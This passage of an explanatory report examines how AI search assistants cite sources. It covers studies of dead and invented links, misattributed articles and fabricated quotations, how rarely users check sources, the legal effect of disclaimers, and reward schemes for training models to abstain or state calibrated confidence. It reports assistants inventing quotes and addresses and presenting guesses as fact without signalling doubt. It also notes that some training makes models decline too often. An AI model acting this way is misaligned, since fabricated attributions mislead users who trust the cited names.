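Failures also varied by subject. In a second test, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered expert questions from 32 fields and cited 168,021 URLs, about 8% of which did not open. Claude's failure rate was 4% in mathematics and 17% in healthcare and medicine.

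This failure is largely fixable. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line link checker and let the same three models use it while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The checker couldn't classify another 10–20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment. The researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, and most were genuine. The model also has to act on the results. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, ran the checker but kept proposing addresses the checker had already flagged.

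### The wrong article

A working link can still lead to the wrong source. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested how well eight AI search tools identify news articles. They picked ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace to the original within the first three results. *Tow Center's Latest Report on AI Search Engines* (Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, 2025) introduces the test, and Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* gives the full results.

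The researchers checked all 1,600 responses by hand and found more than 60% of them incorrect. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Perplexity Pro identified some *Texas Tribune* articles but linked to copies on other sites, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. Grok 3 often linked to an invented address even when it had identified the right article, and 154 of its 200 citations led to error pages.

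The tools rarely warned that an answer might be wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signaled doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses, and it never declined to answer. Only Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles correctly than the free ones but also gave more wrong answers, because they declined less often.

The 60% figure comes from a test that gave the tools a quotation and asked where it came from. Most users instead ask a question and get sources with the answer, so the figure doesn't estimate how often links are wrong in ordinary use. Some publishers had also blocked the tools from collecting their pages, so the right response would sometimes have been to say they couldn't find the source. The researchers ran each query only once, and OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have all released newer models since. Still,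 most of the products in the test named a source when they couldn't find one.

### News answers and their quotations

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a better guide to ordinary questions. It is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant added its own opinions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

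An answer could count toward that widely repeated number merely by leaving out context, so it is not the share of answers that are false. The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers and significant sourcing problems in 31%. Sourcing problems included both claims that the cited page didn't support and answers with no links.

Gemini accounts for much of the total. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The published rates for the other three assistants average about 18% for sourcing problems and 34% for problems of any kind. All four were much closer on accuracy, with significant problems in 18–22% of answers.

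Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. It also credited broadcasters with claims that nobody could trace to them. When asked how the Los Angeles fires started, it attributed several points to CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, but none of its five links went to CBC. The test may have encouraged this, because each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have named the broadcaster without using its reporting. Users who don't name a preferred source might see fewer such attributions.

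In the same study, 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations had significant problems with those quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least.

Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, England, contained two kinds of misquotation. In the BBC article it cited, a union leader said that members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts". Perplexity's version kept the meaning but changed the phrase to "drastic pay reductions". It also quoted a city council spokesperson in words that the BBC could not find in the cited article or anywhere else. Both quotations appeared under the heading "Key Quotes", each with a link to a real BBC article, so readers couldn't tell from the answer which was reworded and which was invented.

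ChatGPT reported that Volodymyr Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair". Those words were in the cited article, but the speaker was Yulia Svyrydenko, a Ukrainian minister. A reader who searched the article for the quote would have found it, and would have caught the error only by also checking who said it.

In the BBC's own part of the study, 37% of 237 answers had a significant problem, down from 51% of 362 in an earlier round from December 2024. The comparison is rough because the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second. In mid-2025, the free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models.

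*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from the German broadcaster DW, which took part in the research, reported that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue it on a rolling basis. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still gave the October 2025 figures in its account of an EBU event in Geneva. Those figures describe assistants from mid-2025, even when people cite them as current.

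### Paraphrases that the page doesn't support

The most common failure in the 2026 studies is also the hardest to detect. For *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research papers and programming. A second model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The assistant had to cite a source for every factual claim, except in programming.

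A model split each answer into separate claims, and the researchers sampled five. An automatic judge then searched for each cited source, read the full text where it could, including PDFs, and checked whether the source existed as described and supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination.

In one of the paper's examples, the assistant correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI used to compare its models, but claimed that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper actually says that the answers should not change over time. Because the citation is correct and the claim is plausible, few readers would think to check it.

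Web search removed most of the faulty references but far fewer of the unsupported claims. The table gives the results for questions about research papers.

| Model | Claims with a faulty reference | Claims the source doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking, without search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
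| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Part of the explanation is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model could find a paper in its search results, cite it correctly and fill in details it had never read. Fan and colleagues suggest that this also explains the gap between the two models, because GPT-5.2 cited more research papers while Claude relied more on encyclopedias. If so, Claude scored better partly because it cited sources that were easier to open, which may not be the sources an expert would want.

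Search reduced hallucinations much less in law than in medicine. In law, the share of Claude's claims that were hallucinations fell from 44.8% to 33.0% with search, while GPT-5.2's rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%. In medicine, Claude's rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2% and GPT-5.2's from 74.0% to 48.8%. Most of the legal questions came from a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues of commercial legal research tools, but HalluHard tested general-purpose assistants, so its results don't measure how well the specialized products work.

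The benchmark is hard by design. Half of its research questions are based on papers with only 5 to 30 citations, and the requirement to cite everything encourages detailed claims. The automatic judge is imperfect. On a sample of more than 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Small differences between models therefore mean little. Such checks are also laborious, as the annotation took around ten hours.

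Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found a similar pattern in longer reports. The researchers, who work at the consulting firm PwC, had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on 130 research questions. Software tested whether each cited link opened. A judge model then decided whether the page was about the same subject as the claim and whether it supported the claim's facts. The table shows six of the models.

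| Model | Link opens | Page is on the subject | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Fewer than half of GPT-5.4's citations supported the claims beside them, although its links opened and nearly always led to relevant pages. A user who clicked a few of them might therefore reasonably but mistakenly conclude that the report was well sourced. Newer models were not consistently better, since GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 below Opus 4.5.

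Onweller and colleagues found that citations supported their claims less often when two models could make more tool calls, such as searches. As they raised the limit from 2 to 150 calls, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still opened and the pages were still relevant more than 92% of the time. The researchers blame information overload, meaning that a model with more pages to combine is more likely to attribute a fact to the wrong one.

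The scoring method may account for some of the decline. When a paragraph had one citation at the end, the software assumed that it covered every preceding sentence without its own citation. This is a reasonable reading of how models cite, but a report with longer uncited passages would score worse even if the model had understood its sources equally well. The judge also counted a claim as unsupported when the judge was unsure, so the low scores include some citations that a lenient human reader would accept. Still, scoring alone seems unlikely to explain a drop from 79% to 17%.

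A large number of links is not a sign of quality either. Rao and colleagues found no gain in reliability from citing more web addresses. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, the answer listed nine sources but referred to only three. The others included articles about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such links "ceremonial citations".

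These two studies used models from 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5, for example, is in neither of them.

### Did the model use the source it cites?

A link can support a statement without showing where the model got it. Suppose an assistant correctly says that Claude Shannon was born in Petoskey and links to a biography that confirms it. The citation would look the same whether the model read the birthplace in the biography or learned it in training and attached the biography afterwards.

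The difference matters when the model's training data is out of date. In May 2025, ChatGPT's answer to a question from Yle named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. One of its links led to Wikipedia's article about Yle, which was irrelevant to the question. The model had probably produced the answer from training data that predated Francis's death, then added links it hadn't used.

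*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the sources that support a statement from the sources that caused the model to make it. When a model misreads a source, that source can cause a statement without supporting it. If the model reads that Shannon grew up in Gaylord and concludes that Shannon was born there, the sentence about Gaylord caused the statement, but no sentence supports it.

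The method removes parts of the text to find which ones caused the model's statement. Software splits the supplied documents into sentences and creates shortened versions, each missing a random selection of sentences. It then gives each version to the model and calculates how probable the original statement would be, without having the model write a new answer. If a sentence mattered, the statement should become much less likely without it.

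The software summarizes the results with a simple equation. If p is the probability of the original statement, then

log(p/(1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here d is the number of sentences, and each v is 1 if its sentence is present and 0 if it is missing. The constant b is the model's value when no sentences are present. Each weight w measures how much its sentence contributed. The left-hand side uses log(p/(1 − p)) because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1, while a sum of weights can take any value.

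Suppose the false statement that Shannon was born in Gaylord has a probability of 0.9 when the Gaylord sentence is present and 0.1 when it is missing. Removing the sentence lowers the log-odds from about 2.2 to −2.2, so the sentence gets a weight of 4.4. The sentence that correctly names Petoskey would probably get a negative weight, because removing it should make the mistake more likely. If every weight is close to zero, the model probably relied on its training instead of the documents.

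Random removal sometimes takes out both copies of a fact that appears twice. Removing the sentences one at a time would be simpler, but it could miss such a fact because the model could still read the other copy. It would also take a separate calculation for each sentence. The software further reduces the number of calculations by assuming that only a few sentences matter and setting most weights to zero. In one of the paper's examples, 32 shortened versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

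Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 versions per answer, it predicted the effect of removing text at least as well as the alternatives they tried, such as measuring how much each word counted in the model's internal "attention" calculations. When Llama-3-8B was given only the sentences the method weighted most heavily, it distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than when it was given the whole text. When the researchers hid an instruction in a document to manipulate the answer, the method ranked that instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

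No comparable test covers the large commercial assistants in the citation studies, so it is unclear how often they used the pages they link to. The makers could find out, but outsiders mostly can't, because the method needs the model's probabilities for its own text. It also takes dozens of extra calculations per answer. For a reader who only wants to know whether a statement is true, it matters more that the linked page supports the statement than that the assistant used the page. How the assistant used the page matters more to a maker trying to fix an error, who needs to know whether the model misread the page or ignored it.

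### What a link leaves unchecked

Requiring a link for every statement guarantees little by itself, because a model can invent the address. Software can make sure the page exists by taking addresses from search results or testing them, but someone still has to check whether the page supports the claim.

A claim may be true even if the linked page doesn't support it. The Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports and received a detailed answer with many figures that appeared in neither of its two sources. The journalist who graded the answer found it nearly impossible to tell whether the figures were real. The rates of unsupported claims in HalluHard and *Cited but Not Verified* therefore don't measure how many claims are false.

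A page can also change after the assistant cites it. Claude Fable 5 suggested adding this to Bacsich's list as "level 0", because a citation can be accurate when the author writes it and wrong by the time the work appears. An archived copy from the day of the citation would show later readers what the page said.

Finally, a page can support a claim that is false or was meant as a joke. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini's answer relied on a satirical radio segment and presented its jokes as reporting. Copilot gave the BBC an answer that described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, based on a BBC article from 2006.

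## Do users check the sources and heed the warnings?

Linked sources and warnings help only if users read the sources and change what they do in response to the warnings. The evidence suggests that most users usually do neither.

### How often people open the sources

The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a British trade body, published results in July 2026 from an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI summary and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

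The survey didn't measure how many users verify what a chatbot tells them, though people sometimes quote the 26% that way. Some people click because they want to read more, and others check an answer by running a separate search, which wouldn't count toward the 26%. The AOP also has a stake in the subject, since its members lose traffic when readers stay inside the chatbot.

*AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026), a companion article, reports that 37% of respondents, and about 45% of those aged 45 to 54, did not realize that AI tools sometimes fabricate information or sources. People who don't know this have little reason to check. But awareness doesn't seem to be enough either, because most respondents did know, yet about a quarter of people who used AI Mode once a month and almost 40% of daily users said they stopped at its answer. Reeves attributes the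 difference to habit, though people who are content with the answers may also come back more often.

All these figures are self-reported. McCormick (2025), in *How Are Google Users Changing Their Search Behavior With AI?*, compares a survey with recorded behavior. The Pew Research Center analyzed more than 68,000 Google searches and found that fewer than one in ten users clicked a link after seeing an AI summary. In a separate survey of 1,000 adults by the marketing firm NP Digital, 42% said they sometimes click through, 31% often and 13% always.

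These results are hard to reconcile. If everyone searched equally often, the survey answers would imply clicks after about 21% of summaries, even if "often" meant only one time in four and the "sometimes" group never clicked. That is more than twice what Pew recorded. The two groups of people were different, but respondents probably overstate how much they click. If so, the AOP's 26% is probably too high. Respondents may also have overstated their clicking in Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey in six countries in which a third said they consistently click through from AI search answers and 28% said they rarely or never do.

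Some widely quoted traffic figures don't show whether users check the sources of AI answers. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website, but that figure covers all searches, including those with no AI answer to check.

When chatbot users do click through to a source, their clicks may matter more than their number suggests. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*, they are more likely than search engine users to click to verify something or to learn about the source, and less likely to click for more detail (51% compared with 59%).

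### Do links raise trust whether or not they are any good?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recorded whether people checked citations and how much they trusted the answers in the same experiment. In March 2024 they had 303 online participants each ask a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers came with zero, one or five citations. Each citation appeared as a small number that showed its web address when the participant hovered over it.

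Participants looked at citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. About 42% of those who saw citations looked at one or more during the experiment. This is a generous measure of checking, because it counts a glance at a web address, which isn't enough to tell whether the page supports the answer.

The citations raised trust anyway. The average trust rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five could be due to chance. For some participants, Ding and colleagues replaced the relevant citations with random ones from other people's questions. After adjustment for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only about 0.13. The increase for random citations is small enough that it could be noise, although the paper's abstract says they raised trust. When participants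 had looked at a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one with no citation. But they trusted the chatbot's next answers as much as before.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people representative of US adults Google's AI answers on nine subjects, such as gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules. Adding reference links made participants trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them. Invented or broken links had as much effect as valid ones. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree. When Li and Aral analyzed each subject separately, the effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine.

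The two experiments conflict on whether citation quality matters at all. One possible reason is that readers can spot a random citation, such as a web address about football beside an answer about the moon, while an invented reference can look exactly right. Real assistants' links are more like the invented references, because they usually lead to a page on the right subject even when that page doesn't support the claim.

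These findings don't justify removing links. In Li and Aral's experiment, participants who got links clicked more and spent longer on the results than those who got the same AI answers without links. In a large experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources, while explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links seem to reassure nearly everyone and to help the minority who use them. For everyone else, a bad link is worse than none, because they trust the answer more but still don't check it.

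People's trust in an AI answer also tracks their trust in the source it cites. In the AOP survey, more than 90% of people who completely trusted the cited source trusted the AI answer, compared with around 25% of those who were neutral about the source and 10% of those who completely distrusted it. This is a correlation between survey answers, but it suggests that people may be more likely to believe a claim when an assistant attributes it to a respected broadcaster, even if the broadcaster never reported it, as happened with Gemini and CBC News.

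### General warnings

An employee who asks a company chatbot how much parental leave the company offers might doubt the answer, check it against the staff handbook, and decide whether to act on it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, call these skepticism, verification and reliance, and point out that each can occur without the others. The employee may doubt the answer but follow it anyway, or open the handbook and miss the error.

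Their June 2026 review covers 18 studies. Nearly all measured reliance, and few measured skepticism directly. So when a warning doesn't change reliance, researchers often can't tell whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check, or checked and found nothing. The review is about chatbots that speak for an organization, such as an airline or a hospital, but few studies have tested these, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks such as trivia questions, product searches and simulated advice.

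Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures to add but have the weakest and most mixed effects. The most direct test is a randomized trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, in which medical students used ChatGPT to work through diagnoses with or without the standard warning. The warning did not significantly change how they took ChatGPT's advice. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a message that discredited AI as a source made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly weaken the effect of the particular false claims they then read.

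Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that warnings can backfire, because some people take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. The evidence is thin. Todkar had 52 people rate short paragraphs on finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer at the top, at the end in plain or bold type, or nowhere. Position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, barely below the 3.26 for a banner at the top, so the question can't have measured influence well. The claim about honesty rests on written comments from some participants.

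Blanchard and colleagues note that organizations that post disclaimers usually also market their systems as reliable, which can undo any doubt the disclaimers create.

### Warnings about particular claims

In principle, a warning on specific answers can help users find more errors than a general banner. Suppose an assistant gives a hundred answers, ten of them wrong, and the user has time to check twenty. If a banner under every answer persuades the user to check twenty at random, the user will find two errors on average. If the assistant instead marks twenty answers as doubtful, including eight of the wrong ones, a user who checks those twenty will find eight. The gain depends entirely on how well the marks separate wrong answers from right ones, and marks unrelated to accuracy are no better than the banner.

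Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared the two approaches directly. Their 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from pictures, with advice from a language model. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw highlighting on the words the model was uncertain about, and others got advice that implied an answer without stating it.

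Each method reduced overreliance in at least some settings. But none generally made people better at following good advice while rejecting bad advice, and some participants became more confident after relying on the model when they shouldn't have. The highlighting did not have the advantage expected from the arithmetic. Results also differed between the two tasks, and Bo and colleagues warn against assuming that a method that works on one task will work on another.

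Li and Aral also tested highlighting, using orange for text in which the model had low confidence and, for some participants, green for high confidence. Both versions lowered trust, but participants also clicked less and spent less time on the results, so the highlighting didn't get them to check. The experiment can't show whether the loss of trust was deserved, because Li and Aral measured trust and not whether participants could tell true statements from false ones.

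The evidence is more encouraging for warnings about particular kinds of task. Cabrera and colleagues (2023), as described by Blanchard and colleagues, told people where an AI system tends to fail. Across three types of task, people caught more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately. Users of an assistant might be told, for example, that it often gets page numbers wrong. They would then know what to look up, whereas orange text only signals a possible error. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) also narrowed the gap between people's confidence in a model and its accuracy by matching the wording of its explanations to its internal confidence.

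Blanchard and colleagues call targeted information promising but the evidence limited, which seems right. No study in their review compared different kinds of content, such as medical doses and opening hours, in the same experiment, so nobody knows whether people would check the riskier kind more carefully without help. Giving users targeted information also requires knowing where the system fails.

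Instead of relying on general warnings, the researchers propose making the riskier parts of an answer visible and making checking easier. They also describe measures to take before the user sees an answer, such as grounding answers in verified documents and having a person review some answers. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) separately advises companies to log answers for later review and to give users a way to reach a human before they act on anything important. These precautions are sensible, but TechRepublic offers no test of them.

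A more accurate model would not fix everything either. In Bean and colleagues' (2026) study of 1,298 people, language models working alone identified relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models as assistants identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than people using their ordinary resources.

### What warnings do in law

A warning can matter legally even if hardly anyone heeds it, because a court may ask what a reasonable reader would have understood or whether the company took enough care. Three cases have tested parts of this.

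In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Its answer linked to the airline's bereavement page, which said the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused.

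In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given a customer misleading information, and the customer had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The link to the correct policy did not help the airline, because customers had no reason to think that one part of the site was more accurate than another.

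The decision doesn't mention any warnings, so it leaves their effect open, and Blanchard and colleagues read too much into it when they cite it as a sign that disclaimers give limited protection. Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff without giving the tribunal a copy, so a contractual defense might succeed in a better-prepared case. The airline also gave no information about the type of chatbot. An older scripted program could have repeated outdated text, so the false policy may not have been a hallucination. The decision is also a small-claims ruling, which doesn't bind other courts.

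Warnings were central to *Walters v. OpenAI*. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary that said the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial.

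*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the order at length. The court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, or that it acted with "actual malice" (knowing that a statement is false, or recklessly disregarding whether it is), which US law requires for some claims by public figures. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

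OpenAI's warnings counted toward the first two grounds. In a court filing, OpenAI quoted the line below the text box, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", along with a notice at login and terms of use that told users to verify the output. The court treated such warnings, and OpenAI's work to reduce hallucinations, as part of the company's effort to avoid harm. Walters offered no expert to dispute that evidence.

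But Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. He knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", he sat on the foundation's board, and ChatGPT's training data ended before the lawsuit began. He knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The ruling doesn't settle what happens if a reader believes the accusation and passes it on, or if the victim is a private person who loses a job over it. Someone who doesn't know that AI fabricates, like 37% of the AOP's respondents, is not obviously "a reasonable user like Riehl". According to Goldman's blog, there would be no point in bringing such claims if disclaimers alone could defeat them. The court did not hold that disclaimers alone are enough, and other courts don't have to follow a trial court's ruling.

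In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into whether the Chinese company DeepSeek was telling users too little about hallucinations. According to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, DeepSeek had shown only a generic notice that its answers were "for reference only", with no Italian translation.

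The authority closed the case in December 2025 after DeepSeek made binding commitments. The company agreed to translate its terms and conditions and to put a permanent banner in Italian below the text box, telling users to verify the answers. It also agreed to show another banner in conversations about legal, medical or financial matters. This second banner is more specific than the usual disclaimer, but it depends on the subject of the question, not on how likely the answer is to be wrong. DeepSeek also promised technical work to reduce hallucinations, but said that no current method can eliminate them.

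The case ended in commitments, so the authority never decided whether the old notice broke the law. Its decision doesn't bind other companies, though the Italian Competition Authority (2026) has since announced similar commitments from the French company Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI. The published terms describe what the banners must tell users but don't mention measuring whether users check more answers as a result. It is also unclear which regulator is in charge. Italy's communications authority declined to give an opinion because it thought DeepSeek might fall under the EU's Digital Services Act, which it enforces. The competition authority disagreed, partly because web search is optional in DeepSeek.

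## Can a model be trained to decline instead of fabricating?

Because few users check an answer, developers have good reason to keep a model from stating its guesses as fact. Training can do more to prevent this than written instructions can. It can reward the model for declining to answer when it would otherwise be wrong, or for giving an accurate confidence level with each answer.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

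In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and compares each score with the group's average.

*TruthRL* (2025) explains why ordinary scoring suppresses abstention. Suppose a model is asked twice where Claude Shannon was born, and answers "I don't know" once and "Gaylord", which is wrong, the other time. If everything except a right answer scores −1, both responses equal the average, so training favors neither. If abstaining scores 0 instead, the average is −0.5. The abstention is then above average and the wrong answer below it, so training favors abstaining. In the paper's experiments, abstention quickly fell to nearly zero under the first scheme, but a meaningful amount remained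 under the second.

The second scheme can teach the model to abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) points out that many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If six of eight responses are wrong and two are abstentions, the average score is −0.75 and each abstention scores 0.75 above it. Every such group pushes the model toward abstaining, even on questions it might have learned to answer. Once all eight responses are "I don't know", every score equals the average and the model stops learning from that question. *KARL* found that this can happen early in training and that the model doesn't recover.

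One remedy is to set the reward for abstaining separately for each question. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this by using the model's several attempts at a question to measure its confidence. The method beat a fixed reward on 17 of 31 test sets, barely more than half, without losing accuracy, so its advantage seems modest.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for declining to answer affects both accuracy and the number of wrong answers. A moderate reward reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Developers can therefore adjust how cautious a model is, but caution alone doesn't make the model better at recognizing which of its answers are wrong.

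### Training a model to state its confidence

A model can also answer every question and say how confident it is, leaving the user or the product to decide what to do with doubtful answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with a reward that combines correctness and calibration:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

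| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |

If an answer has a probability p of being right, its average reward works out to

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term disappears only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. What remains is p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore gains nothing by trading accuracy for calibration, as the paper's theorem establishes.

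The reward must include both correctness and calibration, because wrong answers given with 0% confidence are perfectly calibrated. The choice of calibration penalty also matters. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, so training would favor the wrong answer.

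Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers supplied eight paragraphs, but removed one of the two necessary ones in a third of cases and both in another third, so the model often had to answer from incomplete evidence. For comparison, they trained the same base model to maximize correctness alone.

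The table uses two measures of confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence. AUROC, which measures discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

| Training | Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
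|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and calibration | HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| None (base model) | Six other sets | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | Six other sets | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and calibration | Six other sets | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training on correctness alone, the model's stated confidence was useless. Its calibration error was 0.37, the same as that of a model that is right 63% of the time and always claims 100% confidence. The combined reward nearly eliminated this error on HotpotQA and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. On mathematics problems, it lowered the error from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy.

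Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from having the model write about its uncertainty. When the researchers prompted the correctness-only model to analyze its doubts before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

The results are weaker on unfamiliar questions. On the six other sets, the model's stated confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. The researchers tried preparing the model for the mathematics training with a few hundred written examples of uncertainty analysis. This improved calibration further but cut accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

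Discrimination also improved much less than calibration. An AUROC of 0.69 means that in about three out of ten pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer has the higher confidence. A product that withheld every answer below a confidence cut-off would therefore lose many right answers and still show users wrong answers that had high confidence.

### How often leading models guess

The most useful public measure of abstention in current models is AA-Omniscience, a test run by the company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model can't search and is told to answer only if it is confident.

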